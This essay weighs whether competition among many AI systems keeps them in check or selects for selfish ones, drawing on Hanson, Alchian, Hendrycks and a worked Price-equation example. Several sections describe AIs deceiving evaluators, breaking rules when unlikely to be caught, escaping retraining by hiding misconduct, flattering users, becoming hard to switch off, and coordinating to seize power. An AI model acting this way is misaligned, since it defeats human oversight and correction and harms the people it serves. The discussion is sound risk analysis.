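# Natural selection among AI systems: safeguard or danger

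## What natural selection among AI systems means

Natural selection among AI systems occurs when some variants of AI spread more than others because people or programs copy, imitate or keep using them, so the traits of those variants become more common. This process doesn't require genes. It happens on a small scale when a company replaces one chatbot with a rival that its staff prefer, or when a programmer builds a new product on a popular older model.

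Some economists and some AI safety researchers both expect many AIs to compete for customers and resources, but they disagree about which AIs this competition will favour. The economists find the prospect reassuring because they think competition will keep AIs useful and stop any one of them from getting out of hand. The safety researchers find it alarming because they think competition will reward the wrong AIs.

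### One AI or many

The economists were answering an older fear, the single-takeover scenario, in which one AI system or project quickly outgrows all its rivals and controls the future. This scenario frightens people mainly because the winning system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers or users want. Misalignment can be minor. For example, a firm that wants an assistant to settle customers' complaints might train it by counting how many complaints it closes. If the assistant learns to close complaints without settling them, it is misaligned, but the firm can notice this and fix it. If a misaligned system had already outgrown all its rivals, nobody would be in a position to fix it.

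The many-AI scenario, which some writers call multipolar, is a future with many AI systems of comparable strength. The economists' critique is that people who fear a takeover by a single AI overlook competition among many AIs, firms and states. On this view, a misaligned AI is one competitor among thousands, and the others have strong reasons to hold it back.

Many safety writers now accept the economists' premise that AIs will multiply and improve gradually. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, finds this more reasonable than expecting one AI to go from incompetent to omnicompetent almost overnight. He notes that several AIs can work in parallel and that militaries and households will want different systems. But he argues that competition among these AIs favours selfish ones, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

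### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection applies to AI only if AI systems meet its requirements. The standard account of these comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness, or success at reproducing, is partly inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains that the third principle is stricter than necessary, because only the trait has to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height never affects reproduction again. Lewontin's later wording reflects this, and it gives the three conditions that writers on AI mostly use: variation, inheritance and different rates of spread.

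Variation is common among AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. Customers adapt the same basic agent to different jobs and give it different rules. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous one telling its agent not to get caught.

Inheritance requires new versions to resemble the ones they come from. A developer can copy an AI's files exactly or modify an existing model, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the data and designs of successful earlier ones. Godfrey-Smith points out that parents and offspring only have to be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. Developers can also build what one system has learned into the next, a form of inheritance that most animals lack. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classifies this as "Lamarckian" evolution, after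 the old theory that parents pass on characteristics they acquire during life.

The last condition, different rates of spread, holds whenever some agents win more users than others. If a cheap and accurate purchasing agent attracts twice as many customers as a slow one, firms will run more copies of it and competitors will imitate it. Hendrycks cites web browsers as a precedent. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster rivals such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's traits thus spread into a competitor's product.

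People do much of the choosing in all these examples, but Godfrey-Smith does not think the contrast between natural and artificial selection matters much in theory, since preference and choice drive many cases that biologists call natural. He does not require variation to be random either. Selection can still operate when engineers design each new variant for a purpose, though it then explains less of the outcome.

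The claim that AI systems can meet the conditions for natural selection is modest, and even critics of Hendrycks accept it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development fits the minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and that AI evolution is so far less Darwinian. The debate has since moved to how quickly this might change. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write that Boudry agrees uncontrolled AI evolution is a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is.

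### What spreads and what people want

Selection favours the fittest variants, meaning those that spread most relative to others, whether or not they are good for people. Fitter variants are often better for people too, because people tend to adopt tools that help them, but a variant can also spread for reasons other than usefulness. Hendrycks observes that a product can gain users by being useful or by only appearing useful, and he cites the companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos because the format had spread so well.

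The definition of fitness can settle whether selection looks like a safeguard or a danger without anyone noticing. A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* gives performance as the AI counterpart of reproductive fitness. If fitness were simply performance at tasks people care about, selection would be beneficial almost by definition. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead defines fitness as the computing resources that people allot to an AI's descendants, and people can allot these badly. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators brings an AI more resources than its real ability alone would, evolution in his model selects for both ability and deception. The economists' optimism depends on the gap between how well an AI spreads and how useful it is staying small.

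In this literature, an AI is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread the system or its traits at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks bases this idea on animal behaviour. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Genes for such behaviour spread because it helps the animals reproduce, even when, as with the fluke, no malice is involved.

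This definition of selfishness is broad. For Hendrycks, an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard a spreadsheet that displaces a bookkeeper might qualify. An AI can therefore be selfish in the behavioural sense without scheming or being dangerous. The serious claim in the safety argument is the narrower one that the traits that spread best among capable AIs will include deceiving people and taking power from them.

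### The Price equation and a worked example

Lewontin's conditions are a test for whether selection is at work, but not for how strong it is or whether something else cancels it. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which all the conditions hold but the population does not change. In a group of twelve, richer individuals have more children, and children's wealth strongly tracks that of their parents. But children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, by just enough to offset the richer individuals' extra children, so the next generation has exactly the same spread of wealth as the last.

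George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a formula that keeps these two forces apart. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads:

change in average z = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any numerical trait, w is the fitness of each variant, and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. Cov(w,z), the covariance of fitness and trait, measures how much the two vary together. It is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster, and dividing it by w̄ gives the part of the change due to selection. In the second part, Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies, and E is the average over the population, weighted by fitness. This part covers change in transmission, and Frank stresses that it includes everything the first part leaves out. Copying errors and deliberate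 changes to the copies both belong here.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts work against each other. Suppose 10 of 100 AI agents are willing to break some rule when this helps them finish a job, and those 10 spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest. Let z be 1 for a rule-breaker and 0 for a rule-keeper, so that average z is the rule-breakers' share, 10%. Fitness, w, is 1.2 for rule-breakers and 1 for the rest, so average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z, 0.12, minus the product of the two averages, 0.102, which gives 0.018. Dividing by 1.02 gives an increase of about 1.8 percentage points, so the rule-breakers' share after one generation is about 11.8%.

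A change of that size is easy to overlook, but if the advantage stays at 1.2, the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-keepers grows by a fifth every generation, and rule-breakers pass half of the population at the 13th. That would take 13 years at a firm that replaces its agents once a year, and about three months at one that updates them weekly.

Now suppose the developers retrain the agents, turning a quarter of the rule-breakers' copies back into rule-keepers in each generation. The selection part stays the same, but the transmission part becomes 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.25) = −0.03. Dividing by 1.02 gives a loss of about 2.9 percentage points. This is larger than the gain from selection, so the rule-breakers' share falls to 8.8%. At the starting share, the two parts would balance if retraining corrected 15% of the copies.

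The break-even correction rate is 15% only while rule-breakers are scarce. As they become common, they compete mostly with one another, their edge over the average agent shrinks, and a lower rate is enough to stop their share from growing. Weak correction therefore lets rule-breakers grow only to a certain share, as the table shows for the same starting population.

| Copies of rule-breakers corrected per generation | Rule-breakers' share after one generation | Share in the long run |
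|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | approaches 100% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 70% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 40% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 25% | 8.8% | approaches 0% |

The size of the advantage matters just as much. If the rule-breakers spread 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.2 times, the same 25% retraining rate would no longer contain them, and their share would rise to 10.7% in the first generation.

Most of the dispute between the economists and the safety writers is about the size of two terms in this formula, the advantage that bad traits bring and the strength of human correction. Someone who thinks customers punish rule-breaking will put the advantage near zero or below it, and a negative advantage helps the people doing the correcting. The same formula gives a rising share of systems with bad traits if rule-breaking is profitable and firms under pressure skimp on retraining, as others expect.

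The formula cannot settle which of them is right. It is an identity, true of any population, and some biologists have complained that it is therefore empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that the equation is meant to define the components of evolutionary change, and that predicting the change takes a more specific model with its own assumptions. The figure of 13 generations above, for example, depends on assuming a constant advantage of 1.2. As Hendrycks remarks, the Price equation contains no reference to genetics, so Darwinian reasoning can extend to AI. But determining whether the traits that spread would be bad requires evidence about w and Δz.

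The illustration also overstates the effect of retraining, because it assumes that retraining reaches every kind of rule-breaker equally. Developers can correct only what they detect. Agents that break rules in ways their overseers miss would escape retraining and keep their advantage, so a population under steady correction could come to consist of rule-keepers and well-hidden rule-breakers. People may also have less scope to retrain AIs in future. Harris assumes that once AIs design their own successors, people will still decide which designs receive computing power but will not control which designs the AIs propose. Human influence would then work only through w.

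The question is much older than AI. Samuel Butler, an English novelist then living in New Zealand, raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he published in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He wrote that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He expected machines to eventually rule humans but treat them kindly, because machines would need people in order to reproduce. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

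## The economists' case that competition keeps AI in check

Butler thought that machines would spread according to how useful they were to people. Economists have a similar theory about firms, in which customers decide through their spending which ones survive. Economists who are relaxed about AI usually take this theory for granted, but its original versions claim less than people often suppose.

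### How markets select firms

Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that managers do not know enough to do this. The UCLA economist Armen Alchian partly agreed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that a manager who cannot foresee the results of a decision has no maximum to aim at. One plan may offer a higher average profit but also a greater chance of heavy losses, and the goal of maximising profit does not determine which to choose.

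Alchian thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm would prevail, because profitable firms survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving once the others have run out of fuel. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no driver changes course.

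Alchian then added deliberate behaviour to his model, since real firms do not act at random. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and they try new things, sometimes by accident when they copy badly. He called imitation, innovation and profit the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. A population of firms can change even if no single firm does. Suppose wages rise and every employer says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average number of workers per machine falls among the surviving firms. In the terms of the Price equation, this change is due entirely to selection rather than transmission.

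Milton Friedman used a similar idea in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. He compared firms to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. Friedman argued that a firm whose behaviour was far from maximising profit would be unlikely to stay in business for long, so economists may treat the survivors as if they maximised it.

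Alchian's claim was weaker than this. He thought a firm survives by doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. He also denied that economists need to assume each firm acts as if it knew their diagrams. Later readers have often blurred the difference. Econlib's short biography, *Armen A. Alchian*, says he concluded that surviving firms come close to maximising profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, write that markets "adopt" the firms that fit best, which lets economists model firms as if they were rational. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both cite Alchian's article as support for their views.

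Evolutionary thinkers have criticized Friedman's stronger version. *A Tale of Two Classics* likens it to "naive adaptationism", the habit of explaining an animal's traits by natural selection without adequate proof. The economist Sidney Winter made a related objection to Alchian. If a firm succeeds by luck and does not know what it did right, other firms cannot learn from it what worked. Winter also argued that firms have less pressure to improve where competition is weak.

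Even the strong version is only a theory about which firms survive, and those firms may not do any good. In Alchian's story, travellers can keep driving only on the road that has petrol, which may not lead anywhere they wanted to go. Economists who expect competition to benefit customers must also assume that firms make money by giving customers what they want and pay for the damage they cause. The optimistic case about AI depends heavily on this assumption.

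### Why Hanson does not expect a single takeover

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued about AI for well over a decade with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety writer who thinks one AI could suddenly improve itself and take over. Both call this "foom". Hanson set out his view for general readers in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023).

Hanson thinks foom would need a very unusual technical advance. The advance would have to be lumpy, bringing a huge gain all at once. It would also have to help with nearly every task, and one project would have to keep it secret while pulling ahead. Hanson thinks each of these is rare and the combination rarer still. The AI would then have to become an agent with goals of its own, and those goals would have to change radically as it grew. Its owners would have to fail to notice all this while testing and monitoring a very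 profitable product. Hanson puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one percent.

That figure depends on how independent the assumptions are. Suppose, for illustration, that one important advance in 20 is lumpy, one in 20 is general and one in 20 stays secret. If these properties are unrelated, one advance in 8,000 has all three. But a method that makes AI better at improving AI would help with many tasks and might also work fast. If half of all general advances were lumpy, the figure would be one in 800. Some of the assumptions may also be unnecessary. An AI could be dangerous even if its goals don't change as it grows, because it could be misaligned from the start.

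Hanson argues from the history of innovation that advances are rarely lumpy, because most of the value, he says, lies in many small improvements. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since it taught itself Go without using human knowledge of the game and surpassed its predecessors. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how big earthquakes usually are, but that two big leaps in a row would be stronger evidence.

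Hanson also proposed a test of whether a field's progress is lumpy. Researchers cite important papers more, so in a field with lumpy progress a few papers should get an unusually large share of the citations. A paper in *Science* had reported that citations are distributed in the same way across most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

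Hanson acknowledged in a later note that the test fails if citations reflect only a paper's rank within its field, because every field would then produce the same curve however lumpy its progress is. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence. A reader raised a different problem, using the example of the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements went into it, and none produced an explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Research can advance in small steps while what the technology can do changes suddenly, and citations would not show the jump.

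AI could also become concentrated simply because big systems work better than small ones. Hanson discussed this in a February 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, about a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, often from separate firms, each with a task too narrow to give it a reason to take over the world. Even learning a new skill and using it would be separate services. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that a single system trained for the whole job tends to beat a structured collection of parts, as had happened in computer vision and language processing.

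Hanson compared these critics with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have studied at length when a firm makes something itself and when it buys it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or when contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. For this reason, Hanson wrote, most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

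Drexler's critics have turned out to be right about general-purpose AI, since one model now translates, plans and writes software, tasks that Drexler would have given to different services. But several companies sell such models, so Hanson could still be right to expect many competitors.

### From many AIs to well-behaved AIs

Hanson's argument that competition will keep AI in check can be written out in six steps:

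1. Innovation comes mostly in small steps, and no project keeps a decisive advance to itself for long.
2. Many suppliers will therefore offer AIs of similar ability.
3. The organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose how the AIs behave, and they pay most of the price when an AI misbehaves.
4. They will therefore test and monitor their AIs, and replace those that misbehave.
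5. An AI that tries to seize power anyway will face the law, rival AIs, and other firms and armies.
6. AIs will therefore harm people in much the same ways as firms, governments and other people do now, and about as tolerably.

The first two steps support the claim that many AIs will exist. The next three support a separate claim, that competition will push each AI to act in people's interests. Hanson moves from one to the other with little comment, but the number of competitors doesn't determine how they behave. Twentieth-century smokers could choose among dozens of cigarette brands, and competition among those brands did not make cigarettes safe. In the Price equation, selection increases bad behaviour if it helps a variant spread and reduces it if it slows the spread, and either can happen with any number of rivals.

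Hanson supports the second claim mostly with an account of incentives. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he considers an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and could replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, and stopped obeying its owners could do more damage before they cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this with a coup by human managers or generals. He argues that the usual defences against coups seem sufficient, and that one owner's loss of control seldom threatens anyone else.

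His historical evidence is that firms and governments far more intelligent than any individual have taken over many roles in the past few centuries, and people do not seem much worse off.

Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog of fellow economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, quoted the central passages of Hanson's 2023 essay and called it "common sense throughout". Cowen has also pressed the pessimists to put their argument into a formal model.

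Hanson admits that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, or to harm everyone slightly through things like pollution, but he considers such cases rare. Where an AI's failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation that made it, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. This is sensible for moderate harms, but a firm worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so without insurance it has little reason to care about the damage it couldn't pay for.

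Hanson later proposed special liability rules for AI that rapidly becomes powerful. In *Foom Liability* (2023), the blogger Bayesian Investor reports that his first reaction was that the rules amounted to a near-total ban on AGI, meaning AI as generally capable as a person. If that reaction was right, a liability rule strict enough to cover the worst case would stop the competition that was supposed to make AI safe.

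Liability also requires a defendant who submits to the courts. An online FAQ about AI risk gives the example of a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The family can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand, and manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. But this works only if AI systems do not bypass, hijack or destroy the legal system.

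### Rival AIs as police

Hanson argues mainly that other AIs will restrain lawless ones. In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that AIs smarter than humans "will have other AI competitors and humans will have AI advisors". His Quillette essay makes the same point about persuasion. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, and people cope by listening to many competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. He expects the same approach to work with AIs.

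David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained as a physicist, made a similar proposal in *Wired* in 2023. He wanted AIs to have separate, verifiable identities so that people could hold each one accountable, and to compete to expose one another's misconduct. A person who faces a clever lawyer hires another clever lawyer, and Brin thought people could deal with clever AIs the same way.

Competition polices AI misconduct best when a rival loses money by letting the misconduct continue. A bank that has to refund defrauded customers has good reason to run an AI that catches scams, so an AI that writes scam messages will face a capable opponent. If an AI helps a factory hide its pollution, the victims may be thousands of people who each lose a little. None of them has much reason to pay for an AI to investigate, and competing factories might prefer to copy the trick.

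Rivals might also cooperate against people. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to coordinate so well that they act as a single system, which would remove the checks that competition provides. Hanson finds this quite implausible. In the 2023 essay he considers a looser form of cooperation, in which a coalition of many AIs violently seizes people's property. He writes that any group that believes it has the upper hand might attempt this. For example, most working adults today could try to kill all the retired people and take what they own. He thinks they are deterred less by altruism than by fear of punishment, the difficulty of coordinating a violent grab, and the risk that a first grab might make a second easier, in which they could be the victims.

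The analogy is less reassuring than Hanson intends. Working adults have a stake in a rule that protects the old because they expect to be old one day, but no AI expects to become human. Hanson could answer that AIs would still fear other AIs later seizing their property. This fear might lead AIs to protect property in general, but they could also agree on a rule that protects only AIs.

AIs that share an origin are also bad at policing one another. Copies of one model have the same flaws, and a competing model trained on similar data may share many of them. Inheritance, one of Lewontin's conditions for selection, therefore weakens mutual policing, because rivals come to resemble successful designs. If five models had each copied the same successful predecessor, the market would look competitive, but the models would not detect the flaws they shared.

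In his Overcoming Bias post about citations, Hanson wrote that preventing AI values from drifting in a world of many similarly able systems would need strong global governance, "a tall order anytime soon". He meant this as a criticism of safety researchers, who in his view must be assuming a single dominant AI if they think that designing one system carefully will prevent drift. But it is also a reason to doubt that competition alone will prevent it, because AIs may stop a rival from robbing them and still all drift together towards something people don't want.

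### Can owners and customers do the disciplining?

The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (March 2023) disputes the comparison between AIs and organisations. Its author agrees that large organisations are in some sense superintelligent, but expects AIs to become far more intelligent than any organisation, so people's success in managing firms is little evidence that they could manage AIs. The author also thinks a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch, and so would not need human customers.

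In a comment below the essay, Hanson objected that this begs the question, because an AI becomes that much more capable than its competitors only after foom. Its intelligence therefore cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a superintelligence at the outset, but owners can also miss early growth for ordinary reasons. Another commenter pointed out that AI developers in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous abilities and no mechanism to halt training when a measurement passed some limit.

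The same discussion also considered whether ordinary software supports Hanson's confidence in testing. Hanson argued that businesses track revenue closely and would quickly notice if many customers left. The reply was that firms find it hard to trace lost revenue to a particular fault, that customers often face high switching costs, and that few providers usually offer comparable software. Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the web relied on, went undetected for about two years until 2014. Only a few people maintained the library, although almost everyone who used it had an interest in its safety.

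Revenue is even less useful for detecting deliberate deception. The critic in this exchange did not expect an AI planning a takeover to behave badly enough to reduce its owner's income before the takeover succeeded. Hanson accepts that AIs might deceive when they can get away with it, but replies that humans do too, which is why organisations test for deception and monitor more closely when circumstances change quickly. His case therefore requires tests that can catch deception in the most capable systems, and although competition gives firms a reason to buy such tests, it can't guarantee that anyone knows how to make them.

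Hanson would leave most work on controlling AI until later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued that people will know more about the problem in future and that resources spent on it now have other uses. He has also pointed out that nobody in 1500 could have done much to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. Waiting makes sense if early failures are small enough to learn from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects the comparison with 1500 because people then did not face a technology that might arrive within a decade or two and cause extinction if they could not control it.

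If AI does develop gradually, customers will still need information, alternatives and money to discipline the firms that make it. The disputes over testing and the number of providers concern information and alternatives. Hanson's own essay for Quillette gives reason to doubt that customers will have the money. He divides the world into three groups: AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. As AIs become more valuable, he expects the first two groups to grow wealthier relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. In a sudden transition, which he thinks is not the most likely outcome but is likely enough to consider, most people would lose most of their wealth and their ability to earn a living wage. Without enough charity, he writes, "most humans might starve."

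Customers who lose their incomes also lose their influence over suppliers. Suppose an AI service starts treating ordinary people badly, and they all leave. If they account for 90% of its revenue, the supplier has to change or go bankrupt, but if they account for only 5% because most of the spending comes from firms run by AIs, the supplier can ignore them. The market for the service could be equally competitive in both cases.

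Hanson proposes that people buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out from a global portfolio of the assets that AIs need, but only if AI suddenly took most jobs. The payouts could preserve people's spending power, and therefore some of their influence over what AIs do. But the insurance would protect only those who had bought it in time or had it bought for them. It would also depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce the claims of people who no longer contributed much to the economy.

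The owners of AIs face a milder version of the same problem. When an owner can't see exactly what a manager is doing, the manager can take some of the benefit for himself, and economists call his gains agency rents. An AI whose work its owners can't follow could do the same, and Hanson says that owners would have to offer it incentives, as they do for human managers. He also says that the economic literature so far doesn't support some people's fear that these rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and humans. But that literature is about people managing people, and the gap in intelligence between a shareholder and an executive is small.

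Hanson accepts that AIs could become steadily richer than humans without any violence, especially if they were more patient or more productive. People might then live comfortably but no longer have the main role in running their civilisation. He is less troubled by this than most of his critics are, partly because he thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants.

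## Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, expects a market with many AIs to produce dangerous ones, whereas Hanson expects such a market to keep them in check. Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023 and revised it in July, but had written most of it in 2022. He explained in a June podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), that he had waited until AI companies were visibly racing so that readers would find the argument more plausible.

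### A hopeful story and a gloomier one

Hendrycks begins with two hypothetical futures. In the optimistic one, a laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. Its researchers are careful and incorruptible, and they sell the algorithm so cheaply that few others develop their own. Nearly every advanced AI therefore reflects their good intentions.

A single winner is the best case in Hendrycks's argument, though writing about AI risk usually treats it as something to fear. If one laboratory designs all the AIs, making its design safe solves the problem everywhere, whereas if hundreds of firms design them, the safe AIs have to compete with the others. Hendrycks thinks the OpenMind story of a single winner is very unlikely, so he expects neither its dangers nor the chance to make every AI safe through one design.

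In his gloomier story, AIs improve gradually and firms give them more and more to do. The AIs draft emails, then plan marketing campaigns, and eventually control bank accounts and hire staff. Managers check the work at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. Firms that hold back lose business to competitors, so people hand over power without any AI having to seize it.

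### Why he expects many different AIs

Hendrycks gives other reasons to expect many AIs besides parallel work and varied customers. Identical AIs would share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who found a weakness in one could exploit it in all of them, just as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of seed. Groups also tend to make better decisions than individuals. Three AIs that are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will be right 78% of the time by majority vote. In the interview he added that small, cheap models suit routine jobs such as sorting text better than the largest ones do.

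These are good reasons to expect variety, but one company could run a thousand different AIs and get all these benefits without competition. Hendrycks conceded in the interview that a few developers might supply the underlying models and customers might adapt them. Selection would still act on the adapted versions, but those few developers could correct thousands of AIs at once, or give them all the same flaw.

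Hendrycks does not rule out a sudden takeover. He told the Future of Life Institute that he pays it less attention partly because he thinks people can do less about it, which is not evidence that it is unlikely. He doubts that one AI will pull ahead of everything else overnight, because AIs already help to build other AIs by labelling data, writing code and helping to design chips. He expects this help to grow continuously, with some bursts of rapid progress.

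He also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's famous example of an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that in a world of many AIs, such a system would waste resources on something its rivals don't value, and they would have good reason to stop it. Hanson would probably agree that competition eliminates AIs with absurd goals, but he expects the remaining AIs to serve their customers, while Hendrycks expects them to be good at spreading.

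### Whether he took the picture from the economists

Hendrycks compares AIs with products. A product that sells well attracts investment and imitators, so its features spread, and he expects successful AI designs to spread in the same way. This resembles Alchian's account of how firms evolve.

Hendrycks's 87 references include nothing by Hanson, Cowen, Alchian or Friedman. He cites two evolutionary economists, Geoffrey Hodgson and Richard Nelson, as examples of how far Darwin's ideas have spread beyond biology. He also cites Thomas Schelling for a model in which neighbourhoods become segregated even though every resident wants some diversity, and John Harsanyi for an argument about ethics. When he contrasts his view with earlier ones in an appendix, his opponents are safety researchers who think that only the AI in the leading laboratory matters, and he does not mention economists who expect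 many AIs.

Hendrycks may have known the economists' critique even though he didn't cite it, since Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky in public for years. But his stated reasons for expecting many AIs come mainly from biology and machine learning. He also had a precedent among safety writers, and in the interview he mentioned "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 name for competitive traps that nobody wants and nobody can leave. He most likely came to expect many AIs without drawing on the economists' critique, although the two have a common source, because Nelson developed his theory of firms with Sidney Winter, one of Alchian's critics.

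The agreement is therefore some evidence that many AIs will exist, but it is weak, because both sides reason from how technologies have spread so far, and both would be wrong if AI research became automated and one project pulled ahead. The agreement also means that Hendrycks was not answering the economists' strongest point, that owners and customers bear the losses when an AI misbehaves. He grants in one sentence that economic incentives for safety exist and asserts that the desire for performance outweighs them.

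### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to choose safe designs. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Premises qualified by "may" and "tends to" do not justify a conclusion of "probably". If each premise had a 60% chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance of both being true would be 36%. Hendrycks can reply that they are related, because selfish AIs would resist human control, which would leave natural selection freer to act and make AIs more selfish still. His conclusion would then depend heavily on this feedback getting started. In lecture slides from April 2024, he stated the conclusion more firmly, writing that natural selection "will dominate"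 the selection of the most influential AIs, although the supporting premise still contained the word "may".

Hendrycks's claims that natural selection will dominate AI development and that it will produce selfish AIs are also in tension. He does not separate natural selection from artificial selection, because a manager who picks an AI to keep up with rivals is acting under competitive pressure. Nearly all industrial AI development would then already count as natural selection, which makes the first claim easy to accept. The second becomes harder to accept, because much of his evidence for selfishness comes from wild animals such as lions and cuckoos, which nobody chose for their usefulness. Boudry and Friederich think domesticated animals are a better comparison. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), it isn't clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish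 AIs while intelligent people plan their development.

Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak because AIs will adapt slowly, few different AIs will exist, and they will face little competition. But these three conditions affect only how strong selection is, not which traits it favours. If hospitals cancelled their contracts whenever an AI lied to them, fierce competition for those contracts would make medical AIs more honest more quickly than mild competition would. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to think that selection favours selfish behaviour.

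### The AI that avoids getting caught

Hendrycks argues this mainly by comparing two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second is also allowed to risk getting caught when the fine would be smaller than the profit. It can do everything the first can, and it can also cheat. If it cheats only when cheating is profitable, it will never do worse than the first and will sometimes do better.

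Suppose an illegal shortcut saves $10,000 on a contract, and regulators catch one offender in 20 and fine it $100,000. The average fine per offence is $5,000, so a calculating agent gains $5,000 on average by taking the shortcut. If the fine rises to $300,000, the average fine per offence is $15,000 and the agent obeys the law. It then behaves the same way as an agent that always obeys the law, so selection favours neither.

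The comparison assumes that the calculating agent judges its chances correctly. If regulators actually catch three offenders in 20, an agent that expected one in 20 loses an average of $5,000 each time it cheats. The comparison also assumes that nobody can tell the two agents apart. If clients can verify that an agent will never cheat and will pay $8,000 more for it, the obedient agent beats the calculating one by $3,000 even with the lower fine. Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options, because others then believe their promises. Owners also have reason to distrust an agent that is good at concealment, since it may hide things from them too.

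Hendrycks's example is strongest when offenders rarely get caught, the harm falls on outsiders, and the client prefers not to look closely. An AI that prepares tax returns for thousands of small businesses might meet all three conditions, while one that manages a pension fund for trustees who check its trades would meet fewer.

### The traits he expects to spread

Hendrycks expects AIs to spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, partly because of how developers train them. People reward an AI for answers they believe are true. When they are mistaken, they reward it for repeating their mistake, so it can learn to tell users what they want to hear.

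He also expects selection to favour AIs that are hard to switch off. Suppose a firm has 50 AIs it could remove in an afternoon and 50 that it has built into its payroll and ordering systems. Each year it retires 30% of the removable ones and 10% of the embedded ones, and buys no replacements. After five years about 8 removable and 30 embedded AIs are left, so the embedded share has risen from 50% to 78% without any of the AIs needing to scheme or want to survive.

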